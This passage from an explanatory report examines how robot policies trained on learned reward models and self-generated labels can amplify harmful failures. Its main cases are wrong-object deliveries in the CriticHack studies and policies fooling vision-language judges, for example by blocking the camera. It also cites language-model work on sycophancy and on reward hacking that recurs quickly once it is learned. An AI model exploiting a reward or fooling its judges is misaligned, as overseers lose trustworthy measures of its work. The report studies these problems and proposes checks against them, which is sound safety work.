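The new probability of each episode $\tau$ is its old probability times exp(reward/$\beta$), rescaled by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. LWD's target policy has the same form, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger training.

Suppose the cup robot is new to a difficult kitchen and usually fails to place any cup. To keep the arithmetic simple, every episode with the same outcome gets the same reward, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

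| Outcome | Share before | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Share × exp | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.70 | 4.06 | 0.69 | 31% |
| Wrong cup | 14% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 0.51 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 46% |

The reward model scores successes highest, and the success rate nearly doubles after training. But the robot also delivers the wrong cup in 23% of episodes, up from 14%, because training has turned many of the other failures into wrong-cup deliveries.

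Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed that weak training makes a behaviour more common if its average reward is above the average for everything else the policy does. In the example, wrong cups earn 0.65 and the average over all episodes is 0.35, so weak training makes wrong cups more common. Shapira and colleagues used this result to explain why language models trained on human preferences can become more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs. They also showed that the change is small if the starting policy almost never shows the behaviour, because reweighting then has little to amplify.

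Stronger training can make the problem more obvious, depending on which outcome scores highest. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the robot in the table would succeed 65% of the time and deliver the wrong cup 33% of the time. If the two highest rewards were swapped, so that wrong cups earned 0.70 and successes 0.65, success would still rise at first, to 28% with $\beta$ at 0.5 and 42% at 0.1. A team that stopped training there would see only improvement. With $\beta$ at 0.02, success would fall to 9%, and the robot would deliver the wrong cup in the other 91% of episodes.

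### CriticHack: opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) tested whether this happens with real reward models. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. A trial counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm did not do this and pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 millimetres further out. In the other task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby.

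The researchers trained policies against Robometer and against the larger RoboReward model, keeping the weights of both reward models fixed. As a control, they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each training run used 5,040 episodes. They then tested each policy on the same 512 simulated episodes and took the outcomes from the simulator, so errors in the reward models could not affect the results.

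The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of episodes and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Source of reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' own training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
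| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-object failures both rose in every Robometer run. Training with the simulator's measurement raised success by at least as much and had little effect on wrong-object failures. Since the task, starting policy and training method were the same, the difference must come from the reward. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more runs of each kind. Over all eight pairs, wrong-object failures were 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's measurement (95% interval 5.0 to 11.6).

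They also tried a different starting policy and drawer layout, and tracked how the outcome of each test episode changed. Across five Robometer runs, 302 episodes changed from other failures to successes and 189 from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. The formula predicts this pattern when most of the starting policy's failures receive very little reward.

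The collapse was produced by a more restricted form of training, in which Luo and colleagues froze the drawer policy and trained only the selection among 24 fixed patterns of the random noise it turns into actions. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes and successes fell from 12 to 4.

The effect carried over to a physical arm. The researchers ran the simulated policies on it without further training, with 120 trials for each source of reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with the Robometer policies and to 10.0% with the control policies, which were trained on the simulator's measurement. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with the Robometer policies and to 20.0% with the controls. The gap in wrong-object failures could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies had more of them than any of the three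 control policies.

### Why the accuracy score looked good

On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.850. For separating successes from wrong-object failures alone, it was only 0.539, close to chance. The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. There were 72 of these among 424 failures, or 17%, and the AUROC against the other failures was 0.914. The sum is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

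With the second starting policy, Robometer scored wrong-object failures above successes more often than not. Across all test episodes in that comparison, its AUROC was 0.813 overall but only 0.372, worse than chance, between successes and wrong-object failures. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring episodes were wrong-object failures.

To find the cause, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", scores fell almost to zero. But with "open the top drawer", episodes where the robot opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, and those where it opened the top one averaged 0.60. The score therefore depended on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction named. Robometer's training included videos paired with wrong instructions, but evidently that wasn't enough. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on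 another object in the scene.

A reward model that does well on one task may do poorly on another. Liang and colleagues had already found wrong-object errors in RoboReward when a robot learned to handle a particular bowl among other objects. RoboReward produced 45 false successes and only 6 correct ones, while Robometer produced no false successes and 18 correct ones. But in the restricted drawer test, Robometer's threshold classified 89% of wrong-object failures as successes, and only 73% of real successes.

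### A check before training

The reweighting rule needs only episodes from the starting policy, so engineers can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues propose a check in which engineers run the starting policy, label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the episodes with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they compete with, the check predicts that training will make them more common.

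In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other kind of episode, so the right comparison is with the average of all episodes. In the stacking task, however, the starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the red cube, and the right comparison is with successes.

| Task and reward | Average reward, wrong object | Average reward, competing episodes | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
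|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Stacking, decoy in the position Robometer favoured | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, the two cubes swapped | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |

In the two stacking rows, the decoy was nearly the same red as the target. Robometer scored stacks higher when they were made with the cube from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube was there. Swapping the cubes was enough to make a policy trained on this reward learn the right task instead of the wrong one.

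The prediction was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues trained the full policy, and they made seven of those predictions before training. The check used 120 to 512 episodes, a small fraction of a single training run. It also works on video from the physical robot, where wrong-object failures scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 across all the starting policy's trials.

The check requires some knowledge of the policy. In the last row of the table, the average over all episodes was 0.34, so comparing with that average instead of with successes would have predicted more failures, when the failures disappeared. Someone also has to name the harmful outcome in advance. A check for wrong cups would not reveal that the reward model also favours cups placed upside down. The rule is exact only for weak, idealised training, and real training can produce behaviour that the starting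 policy never showed.

### Repairing the reward

If the check predicts trouble, training more gently does not prevent it. With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of the Robometer training, 2.0 after half, 2.7 after three quarters and 3.8 at the end, so stopping early only limits the increase.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that the reward model scores. After each simulated episode, they moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its original position, rendered the images again and gave them to Robometer. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, for example, the new images showed that no drawer had moved. On the drawer task, this raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's measurement. On the stacking arrangement that had gone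 wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object failures fell to zero. On the physical arm, the new policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, less than half the rate of the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

Two further tests showed that the reset itself matters. When the researchers rendered the images again without moving anything back, stacking policies still chose the decoy in 47 to 91 of 128 episodes. A simpler rule gave no reward if any other object had moved more than a millimetre. It failed on the drawer task because the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. The rule therefore removed nearly all the useful rewards, and successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

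Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore each moment of an episode. A team training on recordings from a working kitchen would have to reconstruct the scene in enough detail to edit it, which Luo and colleagues did not attempt. The reset also erases side effects, so if the cup robot delivers the right cup but knocks a glass off the tray, the edited images still show the glass in place and the reward stays high.

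Outcome labels can also repair the reward. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled drawer episodes and used its output as the reward. Success rose by 15.8 points from the second starting policy, and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result. This repair seems more practical for a deployed robot, where people can label episodes from video, but the classifier would need new labels when objects or failures change.

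### What a rising success rate can hide

A loop that tracks only the success rate would have counted every Robometer run on the drawer task as an improvement. Success rose from about 17% to 27%, so a CUSUM that looks for a decline would not have raised an alarm. But the share of failures that involved the wrong drawer doubled, from 17% to 34%. A success detector that accepted either drawer would have shown a rise from 31% to 52%, twice the real gain.

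This matters because some failures are worse than others. When the cup robot misses its grasp, the cup stays where it was and the robot can try again, but a wrong cup may reach a customer. A loop therefore needs a separate rate for each serious kind of failure, based on labels that don't come from the reward model. Catching a large change doesn't take many labels. By the same sample-size formula as for a falling success rate, about 33 episodes give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8.3% to 24.2%, as happened on the physical arm.

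### Rewards that are easy to fool and rewards that are too weak

Reward exploitation is easier to notice when the policy hardly does the task. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, mostly simulated, starting from random actions. The only reward was a model's estimate of progress from video. The paper compared the highest progress each model estimated with the robot's actual progress.

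When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro judged success, they often reported high success rates while the true rate stayed near zero. The policies had found positions that the models mistook for success. For example, a gripper that blocked the camera's view of an object appeared to have lifted it. In a review of 100 episodes, the main error in 42% of GPT-5's failures was reporting success that had not happened. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less prone to these errors.

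Schroeder and colleagues' own reward model, SOLE-R1, writes out what has changed in the video before it estimates progress. Robots trained with it succeeded at least half the time on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5. When robots trained with SOLE-R1 failed, it usually rated their success as low, but its rewards were too flat or noisy for them to learn what to do next. It often missed brief events, such as a gripper first touching a handle, so a robot might tap the handle repeatedly and never learn to pull it.

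Training without the written reasoning made the rewards flatter, and more tasks failed for lack of guidance. Training without recordings of real failures substantially increased exploitation, even though the data still included successful videos played partly backwards.

For a deployed robot, a weak reward is safer than one that is easy to fool, but it may leave a fault unrepaired. If a gripper's pads wear and the reward model barely detects a cup slipping, more training won't restore the grip. A small audit can distinguish the two cases, because people will reject many of the successes recorded under an exploited reward, while a weak reward yields few recorded successes of any kind. The audit also has to record the type of failure, since true success was rising too in CriticHack.

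### Whether updating the reward solves the problem

One response is to retrain the reward model on the policy's latest mistakes, so that later training passes the corrections on to the policy. In EvoHIL, Zhang and colleagues do this through the critic's estimates. Wu and colleagues found that RLER did better with an updated reward than with a fixed one. But both studies measured the benefit mainly by task success, which can rise even as a harmful failure becomes more common.

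The most detailed evidence on repeated updates comes from language models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which they collected new preferences on the policy's latest answers, retrained the reward model and then trained the policy again. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges. The policy exploited the reward model's errors less with each round but never stopped, and most methods gained little after the third round. Keeping the preference data from every round worked much better than using only the latest.

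The choice of starting policy mattered too. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how much the policy could improve, while continuing from the latest one often failed to undo early exploitation. The invented cup robot shows why. After one round, it succeeds in 31% of episodes and delivers the wrong cup in 23%. Suppose new labels lower the reward for a wrong cup from 0.65 to 0.05, and training runs again with the same $\beta$:

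| Starting point for the second round | Success | Wrong cup | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest policy | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| The original policy | 37% | 8% | 55% |

Restarting removes more of the wrong-cup deliveries but gives up much of the progress. RECAP also restarts from its original weights each round.

The corrected reward works here because the labels covered the failure that training had amplified. Any failure that still scores above average will become more frequent with further training. If the reward model also gives high scores to episodes in which the robot holds the right cup over the tray and never lets go, the next round will produce more of them.

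New labels should therefore come from the behaviour that the current reward encourages. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask people to compare episodes from the newly trained policy with episodes from a trusted older one. A deployed team could use its incumbent for this. The method keeps the original reward and learns a correction $g$:

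$$\hat r_{\text{new}}=\hat r_{\text{original}}+g$$

When a person disagrees with the original reward, training is biased toward lowering the score of the rejected episode rather than raising the score of the preferred one, because exploited rewards are usually too high. In simulated tests known for reward exploitation, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that comparing these two policies may not reveal every error, so a version of the method can also search for more varied behaviour.

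Training on a correct reward may suppress an exploit without removing it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a language model took 164 training steps to start exploiting a flawed reward consistently. After 80 steps on a correct reward, the rate of exploitation dropped to 3%. When the researchers brought back the flawed reward, consistent exploitation returned in 22 steps. If robot policies behave the same way, a team that reinstates an old success detector could see wrong-cup deliveries return much faster than they first appeared.

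Updating the reward also fails if the labels contain the same error. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a policy and its judge can settle on the same shortcut when they adapt only to each other. They conclude that the loop needs human preferences or some other outside check. If the people or models that label the cup robot's episodes accept any cup on the tray, no amount of retraining will lower the reward for a wrong one.

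## Training on labels the system generates itself

A large fleet produces episodes faster than a small team can label them, which is a strong reason to have a model label them. A success detector labels each episode, the policy learns to copy those labelled as successes, and the updated policy produces the next episodes for the detector to label. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) notes that if the detector accepts a failed episode, the policy learns to copy it as though it had succeeded.

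### Labels for the policy and labels for the judge

Self-generated labels can train the policy or the detector that produced them. Wrong labels used only to train the policy change the robot's behaviour but not the detector. Engineers who later find the fault can correct the detector, relabel the stored videos and retrain the policy.

Labels of the second kind change the standard by which episodes are judged. Suppose a detector accepts 14 of 20 wrong-cup episodes and can barely distinguish between their images. If engineers retrain it on its own labels, it will assign such images a success probability of about 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, it will then accept all 20, and using it to relabel the old videos would make the labels worse. If it had originally accepted only 6, the same retraining would have removed the error. EvoHIL avoids this problem because it never uses its detector's predictions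 as positive labels.

Labels can also determine which tasks the robot practises. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, a system tested on a physical arm. FIND gives each task a weight of one minus its recent success rate, as judged by a vision-language model. If the robot succeeds at a task half the time but the model's labels put the rate at 95%, the task gets a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the robot seldom practises something it still needs to learn.

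### Why labels worsen when performance falls

The share of accepted episodes that really are successes depends on the success rate $p$ as well as on the detector:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{p\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For the cup robot's 200 daily episodes, and a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, the result is:

| True success rate | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Purity |
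|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 171 | 2 | 98.8% |
| 60% | 114 | 8 | 93.4% |
| 30% | 57 | 14 | 80.3% |
| 10% | 19 | 18 | 51.4% |

The detector is equally good in every row. A robot that fails more often gives it more failures to mislabel as successes, so the accepted episodes are least reliable when the robot most needs improvement. The rejected episodes show the opposite pattern. At 90% success, 9 of the 27 rejected episodes are really successes, compared with 3 of 129 at 30%.

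*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) measured the same effect in a computer game about keys and doors. Its scorer accepted 99% of the clips that showed a success and 12% of those that didn't. Because only about a fifth of all the clips showed a success, 69% of the accepted clips were real successes. Most of the 185 clips it wrongly accepted showed real progress toward success, such as picking up the key.

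A training set with 80% purity can still be useful. If the cup robot started with a 30% success rate and reproduced its accepted episodes exactly, its success rate would rise to 80% after one round and 97% after two. Each round multiplies the odds of success by TPR/FPR, which is 9.5 here.

But this assumes that the detector rejects every kind of failure equally well. Suppose wrong cups make up 5% of the original episodes, and the detector accepts them as readily as successes. The original episodes contain six successes for every wrong cup, and filtering doesn't change that ratio. So the policy settles at 86% success and 14% wrong cups, nearly three times the original share, while the detector reports 95% success.

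### Label accuracy over repeated rounds

In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked self-generated labels against correct answers in every round. Their tasks were arithmetic, mazes, strings of symbols, computer commands and question answering. None involved a robot, but the results show how labels can stay accurate or become less accurate when a model learns from its own answers.

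The study compared two ways to label a problem that is too hard for the current model. A direct label is the model's answer to the whole problem, while a composed label joins its answers to easier parts. For example, 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 combine into 1133 + 2244 = 3377. Joining the answers fails when the right-hand sum carries a digit into the left-hand one. For example, 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 combine into 33105, but 1160 + 2245 is 3405. A filter discards such cases without using the correct answer.

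The model trains on the labels and then moves on to harder problems. Label accuracy changed as follows from the first round to the last:

| Task | Composed, with filter | Composed, no filter | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 8 rounds | Above 96% throughout | 38.0% → 3.2% | 0% throughout |
| Longest run of a symbol, 8 rounds | Above 96% throughout | 94.5% → 89.5% | 87.1% → 54.9% |
| Mazes, 12 rounds | Not tested | 99.1% → 93.8% | 0% throughout |
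| Bash commands, 3 rounds | Not tested | 90.6% → 80.6% | 7.9% → 0.5% |

The declines reflect harder problems as well as self-corruption. Without the filter, nearly all the wrong addition labels came from the joining rule, which fails more often as numbers get longer. The damage was still large. After the last round, the model solved 33.5% of sums with 8 to 23 digits, compared with 93.7% with the filter.

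The model's initial skill also mattered. A model that solved 99.4% of single-room mazes later solved 80.9% of mazes with 2 to 13 rooms. One that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%, because every wrong route through a room made the longer route built from it wrong too.

The filter created a weakness that average accuracy concealed. When the task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol, the filtered labels never contained a run longer than those in the initial training data. The final model was 97.6% accurate overall, but its accuracy was close to zero when a run crossed the join and was three symbols longer than any run in either half. Similarly, if a cup robot's filter discarded every doubtful episode with a glass cup, the remaining labels would be accurate, but the robot would learn little about glass.

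### Robot labels checked against the truth

In simulation, generated labels can be compared with the true outcome of every episode. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, had a simulated arm place a cube in a tray while a fixed vision-language model judged the final image. They first trained the arm only on successes confirmed by the simulator, so the judge's errors did not affect training. The arm's success rate averaged 97.0% over five rounds, compared with 66.8% without training.

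The judge nevertheless missed a larger share of one remaining failure, in which the gripper held the cube over the tray without letting go, accepting 31.1% of these cases without training and 50.0% with it. After training, more of the held cubes were below the tray's rim, where the rim hid the gap under the cube from a low camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 cubes held below the rim and none of 160 held above it.

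The robot also failed this way much less often, so accepted failures of this kind fell from 5.0% of all episodes to 0.9%. The labels therefore improved overall, even though the judge missed a larger share of the remaining failures. About half of the increase in that share appeared when the researchers refitted the policy to all its episodes, good and bad, so learning from successes isn't the only cause.

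The judge then chose the training episodes in eight combinations of judge, task and camera. Final success ranged from 75.6% to 96.4%, compared with 97.0% for training on the simulator's labels. In the worst case, the judge often accepted cubes that lay on the table behind the tray, and training made that failure more common.

Guan and colleagues shuffled the judge's verdicts to test whether the number of errors or their pattern was responsible. Each round kept the same number of false successes and false failures but placed them at random. In the worst case, success rose from 75.8% to 92.8%, and the share of episodes in which a cube ended up behind the tray fell from 15.4% to 1.2%. Shuffling clearly helped in four of the eight combinations. A modest error rate therefore doesn't make a judge safe to train on if the errors all favour the same mistake. The policy was a scripted controller with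 a few adjustable settings, so a large VLA might respond differently.

FIND provides the strongest evidence from a physical robot. The robot arm practised eight tasks with cubes, a bowl, a drawer and a mug. After each episode, a vision-language model labelled it a success or failure by comparing images from before and after. Training used no other outcome labels. Every 20,000 steps, people judged a separate set of episodes that were never used for training.

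Success rose from 55% to 71.9% by the human count, averaged over five training runs with 160 test episodes each. The judge model's count at the end was 70.4%. If the policy had learned to fool the judge model, that count should have been higher than the human one. Fang and colleagues had also tested the judge model on 100 pairs of images, and it agreed with people on all of them, though its error rate could still be as high as 3% given such a small sample.

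The two success rates come from different episodes, so false successes and false failures could partly cancel out. The objects and the room also stayed the same, and each run lasted only hours. The result shows that a good judge can support several hours of learning, but not how long its labels would stay reliable as the robot and its surroundings change.

Any policy update can introduce new kinds of failure, so *RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) updates its failure detectors along with the policy. In its simulated tests, a coding agent writes a program to detect each recurring kind of failure. After every policy update, the agent writes programs for new kinds of failure and revises the existing programs for those that persist.

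### What the retained data leave out

Correct labels can still produce a misleading training set, because the loop doesn't keep a fair sample of what happened. A policy that copies only its successes never learns to escape a situation where it always fails. If the cup robot has never recovered after tipping a cup over, no accepted episode shows how. Qi and colleagues make this objection to Robo-COP, which trains its policy only on successful segments of its own attempts.

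Human corrections can fill the gap, but they cover only the failures that get noticed. *ARMADA* (2025) uses an automatic detector to find failures and adds the resulting human corrections to the training data for the next round. Suppose the cup robot drops 20 cups and delivers 20 wrong ones, and such a detector catches 16 of the drops and one wrong cup. Drops are half of the failures but 94% of the corrections. The next policy gets better at holding cups but hardly any better at choosing them, so the detector may miss an even larger share of the remaining failures.

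Luck can distort training more subtly, even when every label is correct. If a robot grasps half its cups by the rim, which works 40% of the time, and half by the body, which works 90% of the time, rim grasps make up 31% of its successes. A policy that copies those successes will still use the worse grasp in 31% of episodes. With plenty of data, further rounds would reduce this to 16% and then 8%, but with a dozen episodes per round, a short lucky streak could increase it instead. Estimating how often each grasp works, as RECAP and LWD are meant to do, is one way to distinguish a reliable grasp from a lucky one.

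### Automatic verification on physical tasks

In *ENPIRE*, a project by NVIDIA and two US universities, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to improve robot policies with almost no human help. The agents first write a verifier, a program that decides whether an attempt has succeeded. People provide a few minutes of labelled successes and failures, some of which form a separate test set. An agent may study the verifier's mistakes on that set but can't train on it or change how the verifier is scored. Once the verifier is good enough, the agents can use it but not edit it.

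The verifiers use more than one kind of evidence. For a zip tie, the program checks in two camera views that the strap passes through the head, because one view can be misleading. For inserting a pin, it combines an image with the depth of the gripper and an estimate of the contact force, so a policy that learned to make the pin look inserted would still have to produce the right depth and force.

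The agents reached 99% success on tasks such as pushing a block into position, filling a box of pins and cutting a zip tie. An episode counted as a success if the robot completed the task within eight retries. A robot that succeeded on 40% of its attempts would also reach 99% if the attempts were independent. The real attempts were not independent, since the policy could respond to what had just gone wrong, and Xiao and colleagues argue that recovery is part of the skill. For a job where the first failure breaks a glass, the success rate on the first attempt would be more useful.

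ENPIRE updates the policy many times but never trains the verifier on the policy's episodes. This keeps the standard for success from shifting as the policy changes, but if a new kind of pin arrives, someone has to notice that the verifier no longer suits the task and build another.

### Learning from failures with human video

Another way to reduce the bias towards successes is to work out what the robot should have done when it failed. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on videos of people handling objects and then adapted them to robots. The first proposes actions, the second predicts their results, and the third estimates how close those results are to success.

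For each moment in a failed episode, the system finds a similar moment in a successful one and uses it to guide a set of alternative actions. It predicts the result of each action and keeps the most promising one as the new training target. People label whole episodes as successes or failures and reset the scene, but the system generates the corrections itself.

Across seven physical tasks, average success rose from 40% to 81% after two rounds of 20 episodes per task. Chen and colleagues also tested the corrections by returning the robot to 30 failed situations. The top-ranked correction led to success in 19 of them, the middle-ranked in 10 and the lowest-ranked in one. These trials are much better evidence than the system's own scores, because those scores come from the same models that chose the corrections.

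On five of the tasks, training with the top-ranked corrections gave 85.3% success, compared with 62.7% for training without corrections. Training with corrections picked at random from the same alternatives gave 52.0%, so poor self-generated labels were worse than none.

The corrections also came more often from failures that were close to success. In a review of 37 failed episodes, all 14 with small errors produced corrections, compared with 10 of the 15 with larger errors. Three of the eight episodes that no action could have saved also produced corrections, which made up about 7% of the total.

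### Comparing the safeguards

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers, mostly about language models, and ranked checks from formal proof down to a model's assessment of itself. They found that self-improvement was stronger where the check was stronger. Robots rarely have anything like a proof, and the closest substitute is a physical measurement. A scale under the tray doesn't depend on camera images, so a policy can't change its reading by creating a misleading view. Someone can also test the scale with a known weight. But it measures only weight, and two cups of different colours may weigh the same.

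Human auditors can check any part of the task that people have defined, including the colour of the cup. Auditing is slow, so it works better for testing the labels than for producing them, and FIND used it to test them.

Requiring two judges to agree costs less human time, and Robo-COP also uses two judges. How much the second one adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. Take the cup robot at 30% success, with 60 successes and 140 failures a day:

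| Check | Successes kept | Failures kept | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 57 | 14 | 80.3% |
| Two detectors with unrelated errors | 54 | 1.4 | 97.5% |
| Two detectors that accept the same failures | 54 | 14 | 79.5% |
| One strict detector that keeps half of successes and 2% of failures | 30 | 2.8 | 91.5% |

Two models that look at the same image may well make the same errors, so it is better to check a label against a different view or a different kind of evidence. When Guan and colleagues had their judge check a second camera view before accepting an episode, final success was between 93.8% and 97.4% in all eight combinations. The simulation provided the extra views without additional hardware, but a real robot would need another camera.

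In *EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot's policy generates imagined videos of a task along with the actions that should produce them. A vision-language model judges whether each video reaches the goal, and a second network checks whether the actions match the movement in the video. The policy trains only on examples that pass both checks. After two rounds, success on three physical tasks had risen from 6 of 30 trials to 23 of 30, although the robot had carried out none of the training examples. Later rounds brought smaller gains and sometimes reduced performance on a task.

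Discarding doubtful episodes, or abstaining, is simple, but it can remove the examples the robot needs. A stricter threshold helped in several of Guan and colleagues' tests, raising the final success rate from 85.6% to 97.0% in one. In another test, the stricter threshold kept only about a third of real successes, and the final success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%.

Sending the doubtful episodes to a person can recover some of what a team would otherwise lose. Two detectors with unrelated errors would disagree on about 31 of the cup robot's 200 episodes, few enough for a person to review. Reviewing only those episodes would miss any wrong cup that both detectors accept, so the person also has to label a random sample of the episodes on which the detectors agree.

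## Testing, adopting and reversing updates

Even with accurate labels, retraining can produce a policy that is worse than the one it replaces. Testing the new policy on real tasks is the surest way to find out, but it takes time and the robot may break objects such as cups. With fewer trials, though, engineers are more likely to adopt a bad update or reject a good one.

### How Robo-COP prepares an update

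*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* describes Robo-COP, a system that collects its own training data, decides when to train, and tests the result. A language model called the orchestrator writes a short program for each task. The program can run scripted movements or use π0.5, a VLA, for part of the task. After each episode, the orchestrator writes notes on what worked and what failed, and uses them when writing later programs.

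Robo-COP records every action in one continuous stream, whether a script or the VLA produced it, and cuts the stream into skills such as "pick up the coffee cup". A text judge uses the program and its output to name each skill and decide whether it succeeded. A video judge then checks six frames. Robo-COP keeps the skill only if the text judge accepts it and the video judge finds success or useful partial progress. In one case, the text judge accepted a grasp, but the video showed the gripper closing in the air above the cup.

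The judges assess each skill separately, so a good grasp stays in the training data even if the robot later drops the cup, and a clumsy step in a successful episode can be left out.

A controller then decides whether to train. It waits until at least 30 episodes contain a usable skill, including at least ten new ones since the last attempt. It allows three attempts per task. When these conditions are met, a language model reviews the data and recent failures and chooses whether to train or wait. If it chooses to train, it names up to four skills that the new policy should improve.

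### Trying out a candidate during normal work

Every candidate starts from the original pretrained weights and trains on all the skills kept so far. The robot then goes back to work for a trial of up to 25 episodes. For a relevant skill, the orchestrator tries the candidate first. If the candidate fails, the orchestrator can fall back on the incumbent or a script, so a bad candidate doesn't have to ruin the episode.

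The fallback also makes the candidate look better than it is, since the incumbent may finish a job that the candidate got wrong. Robo-COP therefore checks individual skills as well as whole tasks:

$$\text{succ}(W)\ge b-0.1,\qquad r_c(s)\ge r_{\text{inc}}(s)-0.1$$

Here $\text{succ}(W)$ is the task success rate during the trial and $b$ is the incumbent's recent success rate. The other two terms are the rates at which the candidate and the incumbent complete an old skill $s$, which an earlier update was meant to improve. If $b$ is 70%, the robot must succeed in at least 15 of the 25 trial episodes. The check on old skills guards against forgetting, but it covers only skills that the candidate has tried at least five times.

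A skill counts as finished if its completion check triggers or the arm stops moving, so a finished skill may still have failed. A language model therefore reviews what the candidate achieved on its target skills and can veto the candidate. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if it passes all of these checks. Robo-COP can reject a candidate early if it keeps failing at its main skill, but never adopts one early.

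The ten-point allowance could let performance fall over many updates. A candidate slightly worse than the incumbent can pass and replace it, and the next candidate is then compared with this weaker version. Three updates could in principle take a robot from 90% to 60%, although the reviewer would have to approve each one. Also comparing every candidate with one fixed early version would prevent this.

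### Results in simulation and on a physical robot

The researchers compared three systems on ten simulated tasks. Each system ran 100 episodes per task, then 50 held-out trials with its policy and notes fixed. All three kept notes and differed only in how they updated the policy.

| System | Success during work | Held-out success |
|---|---|---|
| Policy never changes | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| New policy every 30 episodes, no checks | 70.3% | 65.8% |
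| Robo-COP | 73.2% | 73.8% |

Robo-COP trained 12 candidates on seven tasks and rejected five of them. It never trained on the other three tasks, where the unchanged policy already succeeded at least 80% of the time. Trying out candidates during normal work didn't lower the overall success rate. Most of the improvement came from better grasping. Missed grasps or drops caused 40 failures in 500 held-out trials, compared with 68 for the unchanged policy.

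The results varied widely between tasks. Robo-COP adopted updates on six tasks. Compared with the system whose policy never changed, its held-out success was higher on three of them, by 20, 32 and 54 points, and lower on the other three, by 6, 14 and 18 points. The 54-point difference came from a block-sorting task on which the comparison system's success fell from 61% during work to 6% in the held-out trials. That system's weights were fixed, so its notes are a likely cause of the drop. Without the block-sorting task, Robo-COP's average advantage falls from 9.0 points to 4.0.

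Robo-COP also did 5.5 points better on the four tasks where it kept the original policy, so some of its advantage did not come from policy updates. Each system had only one learning run per task, and the paper gives no held-out results for the rejected candidates. The checks probably helped, but it's hard to say by how much.

On a physical arm, the researchers shortened the candidate's trial to ten episodes and ran 20 held-out trials per task:

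| Task | Robo-COP's decision | Policy never changes | Robo-COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lid off a pot and empty it onto a plate | Adopted an update | 35% | 70% |
| Place a cup and a roll of tape | Rejected an update | 40% | 40% |
| Put mustard in a bowl and carrots in a pot | Never trained | 40% | 40% |
| Average | | 38.3% | 50.0% |

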